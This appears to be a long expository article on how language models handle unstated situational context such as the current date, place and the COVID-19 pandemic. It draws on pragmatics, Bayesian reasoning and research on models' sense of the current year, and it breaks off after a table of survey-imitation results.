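# Missing situational context in questions put to language models

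## What a question leaves unsaid and how a listener fills it in

People who ask a question leave out what they think the listener already knows, such as the date, the country they live in, an emergency in the news or their health. A human expert who lives in the same place and time usually fills these gaps correctly, often without noticing them. A language model has no place or time of its own, so its answer may fit a different year, country or person.

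Suppose that one of today's assistants had existed in April 2020, and that someone in England had asked it, "Should I visit my grandmother this weekend?" The assistant recommends an early train and suggests flowers as a gift. This example is invented because few studies have put real pandemic-era questions to models. The advice would be reasonable in an ordinary spring. But on 23 March the British prime minister, Boris Johnson (2020), in *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, had told the public to stay at home and keep away from relatives in other households, and had warned that the police could fine anyone who disobeyed. He made an exception for people who went out to provide care or to help a vulnerable person. Advice in the United States could be milder. The Miami Herald's *Do you live with older family members?* (2020) reported health officials' view that it might be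 best to postpone visits to older relatives who lived elsewhere. The right answer therefore depended on the date, the country and whether the grandmother needed help, none of which the question included.

Situational context consists of the facts about who is asking a question, and when, where and in what circumstances, that affect the right answer. A question is underspecified if its right answer depends on information it does not give. When a model answers such a question anyway, its answer presupposes some situation, which is the model's default assumption. Here the default assumption is a weekend in ordinary times.

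*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) formalized the idea for time and place. It describes a context by its type, such as time, and its value, such as 2019. A question depends on a type of context if its right answer differs between at least two values of that type. One of the paper's examples asks which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorized first, and the right answer is AstraZeneca in South Korea and Pfizer in Australia. By the same test, the grandmother question depends on time, place and the needs of the people involved, though the study did not cover needs.

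### Missing context, ambiguity, false premises and ignorance

An example from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) shows how missing context differs from ambiguous wording. Someone who hears "He is in the grip of a vice", and who knows English but nothing about the occasion, still has to find out who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool. Only the last of these is an ambiguity, which a better word would remove. Rewording the question about the grandmother would not fill its gap unless the new version added a fact.

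Researchers often put ambiguity and missing context under one name. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, call a question underspecified if nobody can settle its interpretation without further context. Their taxonomy covers "what's the capital?", which names no country, "the Giants", who may play football or baseball, and a request for the "best" smartwatches that gives no standard of quality. The question in their title comes from a widely used dataset and leaves several things unsaid: which championship, rich in what sense, and in which year. The dataset gives Manchester City as the answer, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered Leicester City, and nothing in the question settles which is right. The two problems overlap, but a listener can resolve an ambiguity by going through a word's possible meanings, whereas filling in missing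 context requires a fact about the world or the asker.

A false premise is an error in what the question does say or imply. Suppose the same person in England had asked, "On which days do the lockdown rules let me drop in on my grandmother for a chat?" The question presupposes that such days exist, and a good listener would correct that first. Whether a premise is false can depend on the situation, so a listener may need the context to notice the error. Zhang and Choi excluded such cases from their data. Their example is a question about the chief executive of Google, set at a date before Google existed.

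Finally, a listener may lack the knowledge to answer even a complete question. If the asker had written out the date, the country and the grandmother's state of health, a model could still have failed because it had never come across the rules. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models hold back when they cannot answer reliably. It distinguishes questions with no agreed answer, where extra detail does not help, from questions that become answerable once someone supplies a missing detail. In its example of a missing detail, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and wants to know how much to give. The dose takes one multiplication, but even a model with perfect knowledge of the drug cannot work it out without the dog's weight.

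The categories overlap, as Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model whose training data stopped in 2019 would have lacked both the date and any knowledge of the pandemic. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that in such cases the model answers a question other than the one the user meant. Advice about trains and flowers is a good answer to "Should I visit my grandmother this weekend, given that nothing prevents it?" The mistake is hard to spot because every sentence in the answer may be true.

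### Why people leave out what everyone knows

Philosophers of language described this kind of omission half a century ago. In *Presuppositions*, Stalnaker (1973) held that presupposing is primarily something people do, and that sentences presuppose things only in a derived sense. A speaker's presuppositions are the background assumptions that "may be used without being spoken", for instance to guide how a listener takes a piece of advice. In his example, one person asks who will win the next presidential election and the other replies, "George McGovern". Both assume that Richard Nixon will be a candidate. Neither the question nor the answer requires this assumption; they make it because it is obvious and each recognizes that the other knows it. A stranger who found the exchange on an undated sheet of paper could not tell from the words that Nixon was assumed to be running. Likewise, the person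 asking about the grandmother takes the pandemic for granted, and a reader could not infer it from the question's words.

Listeners can infer some background from a speaker's words. Stalnaker (2002) points out in *Common Ground* that when a woman says she has to pick up her sister at the airport, a hearer who knew nothing about her family learns that she has a sister. Similarly, anyone who reads the grandmother question can infer that the asker has a grandmother and that seeing her involves a visit, but nothing in the wording indicates a lockdown.

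Common ground is what a speaker and listener both take to be known between them, so neither needs to say it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) traces the term to lectures Grice gave in 1967, and uses an example to show that common ground requires more than two people having the same information. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, and separately emails Barney the same thing. Both men now know, but neither knows that the other does. If she had emailed them together, her visit would have been common ground. On Stalnaker's simplest definition, a group has a common belief if all its members believe something, all believe that all believe it, and so on without end. Speakers presuppose what they take to be common belief, and they can be mistaken.

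A language model's training text may include many pages about the pandemic, which gives it information in common with the person asking, but that doesn't make it common ground between them that their conversation is taking place during the pandemic. Between people, such facts usually become common ground without anyone mentioning them. Stalnaker imagines two Californians in a room when the lights go out. Each immediately knows that the other has noticed, and if both know that the clocks run on the same power supply, it also becomes common ground that the clocks have stopped. A lockdown announced on national television had much the same effect on the people who lived under it. A model that receives only the text of a question doesn't experience such events alongside the person asking, so it can't gain common ground in this way.

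Grice explained why a considerate speaker would not spell such things out. He saw conversation as a cooperative activity in which each person contributes what the shared purpose requires. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six. Grice had doubts about the "no more" part, since extra information might merely waste time, but he also saw that it can mislead, because hearers look for a point in it. If an asker had begun in April 2020 with "There is a pandemic at the moment," a human listener would have wondered why she was mentioning it, and whether the grandmother had fallen ill or the asker was a doctor.

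Leaving things out also saves effort because the listener can object if something is unclear. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that people try to minimize their combined effort, so an incomplete remark followed by a quick check often takes less work than a perfect one. In a recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and she then answers no. Clark and Brennan call this process of establishing that the listener has understood "grounding", and they add that a relevant reply normally counts as evidence of understanding. A fluent answer from a language model therefore gives the asker the usual sign of understanding, even though nothing has established that the model understood. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) summarizes earlier research which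 found that models tend to presume common ground rather than build it.

Majurski and Matuszek (2026) observe in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* that people often assume a model shares their background knowledge, context and intent, so they leave out what seems obvious. The model then answers using assumptions drawn from its training data and the wording of the prompt. Its answer may be correct under those assumptions but useless to the person who asked.

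### The inference as Bayes' rule

Being good at inferring what a speaker means does not solve the problem on its own. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2023) tested models on exchanges such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" and "I wore gloves", where the listener has to infer that the answer is no. People got 86% right. Models that had not been further trained on instructions scored around 60%, close to chance, while GPT-4 reached 82% and matched people when prompted to reason step by step. These results are old, and the weakness was already disappearing. But a listener can understand the exchange about gloves from general knowledge alone, whereas understanding the question about the grandmother also requires knowing what year it is.

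Cognitive scientists have a formal account of such inferences, the Rational Speech Act framework. Its pragmatic listener, as *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes it, considers which states of the world are likely beforehand and how probable it is that a speaker in each state would have chosen these words. The rule is Bayes' rule, which *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) applies to a listener who imagines what a speaker would say in different circumstances. For a situation s and a question q it reads:

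P(s | q) ∝ P(s) × P(q | s)

P(s) is the prior, the probability of the situation before the listener hears the question. P(q | s) is the probability that someone in that situation would phrase the question this way. Multiplying the two, then scaling the results so they add up to 1 across all situations, gives the posterior, the probability of the situation after the listener hears the question.

This example uses invented numbers and only two situations, pandemic conditions and ordinary times. In a pandemic, 80% of askers would not mention it, because everyone already knows. In ordinary times nobody would mention a pandemic, so the probability of a question that leaves it out is 1. One listener knows that it is April 2020 and gives pandemic conditions a prior of 0.99, leaving 0.01 for unusual cases, such as a novelist whose character is asking in another year. Another listener ignores the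 date and uses a prior of 0.05, because most weekends in history have not fallen in a pandemic.

| Listener | Prior for a pandemic | Pandemic: prior × 0.8 | Ordinary times: prior × 1 | Posterior for a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the date | 0.99 | 0.792 | 0.010 | 0.792 / 0.802 ≈ 0.99 |
| Ignores the date | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.950 | 0.040 / 0.990 ≈ 0.04 |

Both listeners hear the same words and reason correctly, yet they end up almost certain of opposite things. The asker's silence about the pandemic is weak evidence of ordinary times. It lowers the odds of a pandemic by only a fifth, while the two listeners' prior odds differ by a factor of nearly 1,900. Silence would outweigh the date only if fewer than about one in a hundred askers left the pandemic unmentioned.

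The wording of a question can also give some information about the situation. People rarely ask whether they *should* visit a grandmother when nothing stands in the way. If the question were five times as common in a pandemic, the listener who ignores the date would raise their estimate of the probability of a pandemic from 0.05 to about 0.17 instead of lowering it to 0.04. That estimate is better but still favours the wrong situation.

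A listener can infer more from an asker's silence about a fact when the asker has no reason to think the listener already knows it. Suppose that one grandmother in ten needs regular care, and that half of the people asking about such a grandmother would mention it. If an asker doesn't mention care, the probability that the grandmother needs it falls from 0.10 to about 0.05. A flat "no" would still be wrong in about one case in twenty under the British rules, which allowed people to leave home to provide care.

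### Where the missing facts can be found

A model can infer some omitted facts from the date and general knowledge. If its training text covers spring 2020 and it receives the date "11 April 2020" along with the question, it can infer that there is a pandemic. Other facts are public but change too quickly or vary too much from place to place to infer safely, so someone has to look them up. For example, Johnson announced that the government would review the lockdown rules after three weeks. Still other facts can come only from the user, such as whether the grandmother needs care or whether the user woke up with a cough.

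The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two kinds of common ground. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, such as dentists, San Franciscans or people living through the same lockdown. Personal common ground comes from experiences that particular people have had together. A model can often make up for a lack of communal ground by inference or by searching, because public sources record much of what a community knows, but those sources do not record what a granddaughter and her neighbour both know about the old lady's hip. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) proposes systems that learn a user's circumstances by observing what they do on a computer, which would let a model look up some of these private facts.

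A model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, limits what it can infer on its own. Majurski and Matuszek list a September 2024 cutoff and an August 2025 release for OpenAI's GPT-5. Retrieval, or fetching documents and giving them to the model with the question, can supply newer facts, such as this week's rules on visits.

When part of the situation remains uncertain, a model can state an assumption and answer on that basis ("assuming that you are in England and she does not need care, no"). It can also give a conditional answer, with advice for each of several possible situations, though *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) counts replies that anticipate possible follow-ups as breaches of the maxim of quantity. Or it can ask a clarifying question, such as "Does she need help with anything?", which takes the user a moment to answer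 and is worth asking when the answer could change the advice and a mistake would do harm.

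## How a model settles on a date when the question gives none

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, answers "Yes" when asked "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?" and told to reply in one word. People take an undated month to be the most recent one, so a person would answer no, because Obama left office in January 2017. Under the same instruction, the model answers "Enslaved" to a question about the social status of Black people in Alabama in June, and "Yes" to "Were any mammoths still alive in December?" It names Adolf Hitler when asked who ruled Germany on the 7th of December. It usually gives such answers a probability close to 100%. The results are the same with other months, and with George Washington in place of Obama.

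These examples come from informal trials with few systematic tests, and the Germany question was partly hand-picked. GPT-4o, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude and Gemini showed the same tendency, but the trials don't show how common it is. The one-word limit also makes the answers look worse because it leaves no room to state an assumption. When GPT-4.1 could answer the Alabama question in a full sentence, it usually made clear that it was describing an earlier era. A reader could then notice the wrong year, though the answer would still be useless to someone who meant last June.

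Longer reasoning did not help with the mammoth question. In its visible reasoning, Gemini interpreted the question as whether the species had ever lived through a December, and it answered yes. When the user asked whether it was sure, it offered another reading, whether a mammoth was alive in the final December before the species died out. It never mentioned the most recent December, where a person would start. Gemini went through possible meanings of the question, which is the right approach to an ambiguous word, but it was missing today's date.

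The answer about Germany even depends on the day of the month. Asked whether the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December were Nazis, GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100%. For the 12th, the probability fell to 20%. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so the model probably fills in the year that texts most often attach to that day. In Bayesian terms, a person has a strong prior for the most recent December, and the day hardly changes it. GPT-4.1 behaves as if it had no strong prior for the present, so the day can greatly change its answer. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning fit this pattern less well, giving "yes" a probability of about 50% for both the 7th and the 12th, and a much lower one for the 4th.

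### The two current years inside a model

A model needs a current year to count back from before it can read "December" as last December. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that models have two current years, and that changing one can leave the other almost unchanged.

They measure the first through verb tense. They give a model the words "In 1960 there" and look at which verb it predicts next. If it favours "was" or "were", it is treating 1960 as past. If it favours "is", "are" or "will", it is treating the year as present or future. Repeating this for every year in a range gives the associative current year, which is the first year y for which

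p_y(past) < p_y(present or future)

Each side is the sum of the probabilities of the verbs in that group. On average, these five verbs account for more than 90% of the probability in each of the 13 models measured this way.

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked for the current year. The researchers used ten requests, including one for a story that is about the current year and begins with it, and averaged the years in the responses.

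A model acquires the associative year during pre-training, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Much of the evidence comes from OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public and whose pre-training has two stages that use different text. From the first stage to the second, the tense-based year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers also counted which tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training text, and the turning point in those counts moved from 2020 to 2024. The model's "now" is therefore roughly the year at which its training text stops using the past tense. Across the 13 pre-trained models, the associative year was close to the training cutoff, missing it by 0.85 years on average.

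The year a model states comes later, in supervised fine-tuning, when the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. Before fine-tuning, the small OLMo 2 model answered the ten requests with years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterward, it answered all ten with 2023, which was both the cutoff of the fine-tuning data and the most common year in it.

Two further experiments separated the causes. The researchers first fine-tuned the small model on the same data without any example that contained a number of 1,000 or more, which removed the years. The model gave a year for nine of the ten requests, and it was 2021 each time. They then kept the years but added a constant to each, and the year the model gave shifted with them. Adding 200, for example, produced 2223. Training a model to follow instructions therefore makes it give one consistent year, and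 the years in the training examples largely determine which one.

The model also seems to use different mechanisms for the two years. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers ran two prompts with different years and copied a single component of the network's internal activity from one run into the other, at the last token of the year. The predicted verb then changed tense to match the copied year. This worked in layers 4 to 22, while copying a random component did not control the tense. For the declared year, they found no such mechanism shared across prompts. When they switched off parts of the network, different parts mattered for "Current year:" and "What is the date today?", and the strongest effects were often at the first word of the prompt, even if that word had nothing to do with time.

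If a model had only one current year, anything that changed it would change both measures. The researchers tried three methods on the small model. They stated the year in the system prompt (the text a developer or provider places before the user's message), fine-tuned the model on data with shifted years, and edited its weights directly, once to change the declared year and once to change the tense.

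| Method | Declared year | Tense-based year |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt, 351 target years | Correct for 94.6% | Correct for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years, 8 targets | Within one year for all 8 | Correct for 1, within three years for 3 |
| Weight edit aimed at the declared year, 8 targets | Correct for all 8 | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Weight edit aimed at the tense, 8 targets | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years for all 8 |

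The 94.6% is for a version fine-tuned with a year in the system prompt. A version without that training declared the right year for 50.7% of the targets. The 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, declared the prompted year every time, but their tense matched it for only about 1% of targets. The 27-billion-parameter version's tense matched for 53.3%, the highest rate of any model. Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters declared the prompted year for 29.6% of targets.

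The 1.7% is less alarming for someone using a model than it looks, because the targets ran from 1900 to 2250, whereas a real date is usually within a few years of the cutoff. The small model's tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave, and it matched the prompt when the given year was 2029. The test also measures only the verb after a three-word fragment, and a model could get that verb wrong but still correctly tell a user who the president is. A more worrying possibility is that a model repeats today's date when asked for it but ignores it when interpreting an undated "December". The tense results make that plausible but do not establish it, because the researchers did not test undated months.

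### Which year's facts a model gives

In a smaller test from the same study, closer to what users ask, Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the two OLMo 2 models about 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. They worded each question three ways and gave no date. Before fine-tuning, 81% of the answers had once been true but were out of date, 15% were made up, and only 4% were right as of the 2023 cutoff. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the time and were right 25% of the time. So a model can use verb tenses that place the present within about a year of its cutoff and still give facts from well before that cutoff. These are small models, but researchers had already seen the same pattern in others.

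Question-answering researchers studied this problem before ChatGPT. In 2021, Zhang and Choi's SituatedQA used the definition of context given above, a type and a value, to build a test in which the question stays the same while the right answer changes. For example, the player who has made the most three-point shots in the NBA is Reggie Miller if the date is 2005 and Ray Allen if it is 2014. Crowdworkers judged about 9,000 questions from four existing datasets for dependence on time and about 2,000 for dependence on place. Trained classifiers could also make these judgements. In NQ-Open, a widely used set of questions that people had typed into Google, roughly 16.5% depended on context. For many of the context-dependent questions, workers then wrote a short timeline with the current answer, the previous one and the dates of the changes. A large share of the previous answers had lasted about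 a year.

Zhang and Choi tested whether a system that looks things up stays current when its documents are replaced, as many researchers had assumed. The system searched Wikipedia and had learned to answer from questions and answers collected around 2018. They replaced its December 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from February 2021, then compared its performance on 267 questions whose answers had not changed since 2018 with its performance on 209 whose answers had.

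| Search-based system | Answer unchanged since 2018 | Answer changed since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia of December 2018 | 27.3% | 7.2% |
| Wikipedia of February 2021 | 26.6% | 11.5% |
| Wikipedia of February 2021, plus training on newer answers | 28.1% | 17.2% |

The new documents helped a little, but a gap of 15 points remained. The two groups had no questions in common, so part of the gap may be because the changed questions were harder. But training on newer answers then added nearly 6 points on the changed questions and only 1.5 on the unchanged ones, which suggests that earlier training on old answers also contributed to the gap. A second system, which answered without searching, got 28.8% of the unchanged questions right and 5.3% of the changed ones.

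Stating the date in the question did not help these systems either. Adding a phrase such as "as of 2017" lowered the search-based system's overall accuracy on the time questions from 19.4% to 18.6%. On questions whose answer did not depend on the date, accuracy fell from 44.2% to 28.8%, so the extra words were mostly a distraction. Naming a place did help, raising accuracy on the place questions from 6.1% to 25.0%. The system had a default assumption about place as well as time. When no place was given, it tended to answer for the United States, where it was right 23.8% of the time, against 10.0% for India and 2.9% for rarely mentioned places.

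By 2024, models had learned far more facts, and the question was which ones they would use. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) collected 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. It tested LLaMA 2, a Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, and compared the model's answers with the correct ones for every year. The answers matched 2019 best. On a 0 to 100 scale of word overlap, the largest version scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022 and 55.9 when any year's answer counted. The model therefore often gave an answer that had been correct in another year but not in 2022.

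Zhao and colleagues suspected that the training text contained little about the latest years because little had been written about them by the cutoff. The model still contained some of the newer knowledge. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five worked examples, raised the score for 2022 from 17.2 to 27.4. Fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers raised it to 27.9, a 62% gain over the original score, even though neither the training examples nor the test questions mentioned a year.

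Two checks suggest that fine-tuning did more than teach the model new facts or a better answer format. The gains were no larger on test questions that resembled the training questions, and fine-tuning on answers from random years did not move the model towards the present. Fine-tuning could also move the model to an earlier year. After it was trained on answers from 2010, its score for that year was 2.8 times as high as before. The default year is therefore partly a tendency that training can change.

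Models have become much better at questions that give a date, but in 2025 they still did badly when the only time reference was the word "current". *MINED* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that can read images, with questions such as which club the footballer in a picture plays for. GPT-4.1 was right 80.9% of the time when the question included a specific date and 37.6% when it used "current" instead. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 85.0% and 34.3%.

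The missing date accounts for only part of the gap. The answer to a question about the present may have changed after the model's cutoff, while many of the dated questions asked for older facts in its training data. The form of the question also matters. When Jiang and colleagues gave a start and end date instead of a single date, GPT-4.1 scored 37.9%, hardly better than with no date.

### What a stated date achieves now

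Many models now receive today's date automatically. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) examined chat templates, the code that turns a conversation into the text a model reads. Templates for recent open models from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI insert a date, almost always the current one, before the user's first message. In Meta's Llama 3.2, it appears directly below the model's knowledge cutoff. The Mistral and IBM templates leave the date out if a developer supplies a system prompt, so developers can easily remove it by accident. Proprietary services can add the date on their own servers. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) left the system prompt empty and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could still give the day's date.

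A date in the prompt also affects answers that have nothing to do with it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine models the same questions under every date in 2024, with all other settings fixed. On multiple-choice questions that did not depend on time, accuracy under the best and worst dates differed by 2.5 percentage points on average and by up to 6. On school mathematics problems, the average difference was nearly 8 points and the largest was 14. Chance alone would produce a noticeable gap between the best and worst of so many dates, and the researchers found no date that helped consistently. In the one model they checked, rewording the system prompt caused about as much variation as changing the date. GPT-5.1 also varied, by up to 4 points over a week in December 2025.

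When Zahran and colleagues compared answers under two plausible dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong across six models and four benchmarks. Overall accuracy typically moved by only 2.3 points because most of the changes cancelled out. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the date, though this gives developers no reason to leave the date out.

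Models do not always accept the date they are given. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). The model's training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model rejected Karpathy's statement that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. It accepted the date once it could get live information.

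Users can be wrong or lie about the date, so some caution by the model is reasonable. But the same problem arose when nobody was trying to persuade the model of anything. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes how Gemini 3 Pro responded to a request to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. In its reasoning, the model concluded that it had to treat the text as a fictional scenario set in 2025.

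In September 2025, the software developer Simon Willison asked Google's Nano Banana model for the main world events of December 2024. Its reply placed the date in the future. Google gave the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2025, so its training data should have extended well past December 2024, and a newer cutoff would not necessarily have prevented the error. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite Willison's and Karpathy's posts as examples of the harm that can result when a model gets the current date wrong.

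A model that searches for information encounters many dates. A web page may carry the date of its last edit, the date a program fetched it and the dates of the events it describes, and the user's question has its own reference time. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the fetch date, which doesn't show when a page's contents changed, could mislead a model.

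In one question, the researchers asked the model which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. They gave it two versions of his Wikipedia page, each labelled with its revision date. The August 2024 version named the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the 8 July 2025 version named the Boston Bruins, the correct answer. The researchers then added collection dates. In one condition, the newer version had a collection date of 16 July and the older one 17 July. In the other, they swapped these dates. Nothing else changed, and a careful reader would answer "Boston Bruins" both times.

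Five open models seem to have treated a matching date as a sign of the right document, whatever the date stood for. Over 595 Wikipedia pages, their accuracy was between 37.6 and 51.4 points lower when the older version of a page had the collection date that matched the question. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 from 51.0% to 3.7%. When the models lost a correct answer, they mostly answered from the outdated version instead.

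Oh and colleagues then tried to remove the effect. When they told the models not to choose by collection date, the models still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points on a separate set of 128 pages. When they wrote the question's date in words, so that the two dates no longer looked identical, the losses were 31.6 to 53.1 points. On invented companies and people, where the models could not rely on memory, the losses exceeded 92 points. However, swapping the collection dates had little effect when both fell months after the question's date.

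Reasoning before answering helped some models. In a version of the test run with reasoning on and off, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model lost 30.1 points without reasoning and 11.1 with it. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano lost 51.8 points even with reasoning.

The swap affected two leading models of autumn 2026 far less. On the 128 pages, it lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 1.2 points at a high reasoning setting and 0.8 points at a low one, and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.4 and 2.3 points. All four differences were small enough to be chance. The models had not simply memorized the answers. Without the documents, they got only 21.9% and 7.8% right at the high setting, and on the questions they had missed that way, the swap lowered their scores by no more than 2.5 points.

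On the invented records, both models answered every question correctly at the high setting. At the low setting, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points, mainly because it gave longer answers that failed a strict match, though 99.6% of its responses included the newer answer. Both models reason before they answer, but they also differ from the open models in other ways, so the test does not show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning. Every question also stated the date it was about, so the results show that these models can keep to a stated reference time when other dates compete with it, but not which year they would choose for a question that said only "December".

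Developers who use weaker models can have a program choose which version of a page the model sees. Oh and colleagues had a program pick the latest version of each page from on or before the question's date and pass only that version to the model. For questions about the earlier of two dates, this raised accuracy by 15.0 to 30.9 points compared with supplying both versions without collection dates. The method requires knowing which date the question is about.

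## Questions that take the COVID-19 pandemic for granted

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the right answers to questions about travel, work, visits and coughs, and the people asking them had no reason to mention the pandemic. The question about the grandmother is one example. Most changes affect the answers to only a few questions, such as "Who is president?", that name the thing that changed.

The change was also abrupt. The United States reported its first case on 21 January 2020 and its first death on 29 February, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 March. Advice that was sound in mid-February could be illegal to follow by the end of March.

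After that, the right answer depended on the place and the month. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) lists the rules in each US state on 8 August 2020, which were used in an experiment discussed below. Three states ordered people to stay at home, 38 limited gatherings and 35 had mandatory mask rules. Suppose someone had asked that day, "Can I have twenty people over for my birthday?" Going by the gathering limits alone, the answer was no in Texas, where the limit was 10, and yes in Georgia, where it was 50. In North Carolina, which allowed 10 people indoors and 25 outdoors, the answer was yes only if the party was outdoors.

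The pandemic had no clear end. WHO ended its global health emergency in May 2023 but warned that the disease was still a threat, and countries had dropped their rules at different times. A model therefore can't tell whether the pandemic is still going on just by comparing today's date with a start and end date.

### Two opposite errors

A model can answer a question asked during the pandemic as if times were normal, as in the advice about the early train and the flowers. A model whose training data stopped in 2019 could hardly avoid this error. Today's models are trained on plenty of text about 2020, so they would make it only if they didn't have the question's date or ignored it. The same error can happen in any emergency that starts after a model's training cutoff.

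A model can also apply assumptions from 2020 to 2022 to questions asked in later years. In another constructed example, someone in London asks in December 2026, "What do I need to show to fly to New York?" The model lists a passport, a travel authorization and a negative COVID-19 test, but the United States stopped requiring the test in June 2022. The error is plausible because models often give facts from well before their cutoff. If a model with a cutoff in early 2025 lagged by about three years, as LLaMA 2 did, it would answer as of early 2022, when many pandemic travel rules were still in force. Nobody has shown that current models lag this much on travel rules.

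The first model's prior probability for a pandemic is too low, and the second model's is too high. Telling a model to keep the pandemic in mind would reduce the first error and increase the second. The consequences also differ. Advice given in April 2020 that assumed normal times could get an old woman infected or her visitor fined, while advice given in 2026 that assumed a pandemic might lead someone to take a needless test or cancel a visit.

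### Models trained on one quarter after another

The simplest illustration of both errors comes from small models that are several years old. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) started with RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in hidden words, and trained it further on about 90 million tweets from before 2020. They then updated it with 4.2 million tweets from each quarter of 2020 and 2021, and kept a copy after every update. The table shows each copy's most probable word for the gap in the same sentences.

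| Latest tweets in training | "So glad I'm ___ vaccinated." | "I keep forgetting to bring a ___." |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | not | bag |
| April–June 2020 | not | mask |
| July–September 2020 | not | mask |
| October–December 2020 | not | bag |
| January–March 2021 | getting | purse |
| April–June 2021 | fully | bag |
| July–September 2021 | fully | charger |
| October–December 2021 | fully | bag |

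Neither sentence names COVID-19 or gives a date, so each copy's answer reflected the period of its training text. The first copy would have given a user in May 2020 an answer for normal times, and the third would still answer "mask" today.

"Mask" dropped out of the top three words in the last quarter of 2020, although the pandemic was far from over. Perhaps people had stopped tweeting about forgotten masks once carrying one became a habit. If so, they left the obvious out of the training text just as people leave it out of questions, but Loureiro and colleagues did not test this. They chose the sentences as illustrations, and a few examples can't show how often a model assumes the wrong period.

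Loureiro and colleagues found a similar pattern in a broader test of how well each copy predicted hidden words in 300,000 unseen tweets from each quarter. Adding tweets from April to June 2020 reduced the error score for that quarter by 4.0%, while later updates reduced the score for their own quarters by 2.2% to 3.3%, so Twitter's language seems to have changed unusually fast in the first full quarter of the pandemic. The copy from early 2020 scored 13.7% worse on tweets from the end of 2021 than on tweets from its own quarter.

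### Imitating people who answered a survey in August 2020

Today's models contain far more knowledge of the pandemic. Zhang and Ma tested whether dates and facts about it help models imitate people who lived through it. They used COVID-Dynamic, a study that surveyed Americans 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021. For each participant, they gave a model demographic details and some survey answers, and asked it to predict the other answers. Researchers call such an imitation a digital twin.

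The main test used the survey of 8 August 2020 and 971 participants. The profiles and the questions stayed the same apart from the name of the event, while Zhang and Ma varied three things:

- **The event.** The prompt referred either to COVID-19 or to an invented "BEIGUO pandemic".
- **The date.** The prompt gave 8 August 2020 or no date. With the invented pandemic, it could also give 8 August 2008 or 8 August 2079.
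- **The background.** Some prompts included a long paragraph on cases, deaths, unemployment, protests and state rules. For 2008 and 2079, this paragraph kept the real figures but changed the years and the name of the disease.

This made 12 conditions, four with COVID-19 and eight with the invented pandemic. Before answering the survey questions, the model also had to state the date and name the major social event the person was living through. Accuracy measures how closely the model's predictions agreed with the participants' real answers, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

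| Model | Accuracy across the 12 conditions | Average error in the date it gave, with no date or background | Replies that named COVID-19, with no date or background |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.765–0.770 | 95 days | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.784–0.788 | 55 days | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.767–0.771 | 94 days | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.736–0.749 | 1,732 days | 93% |
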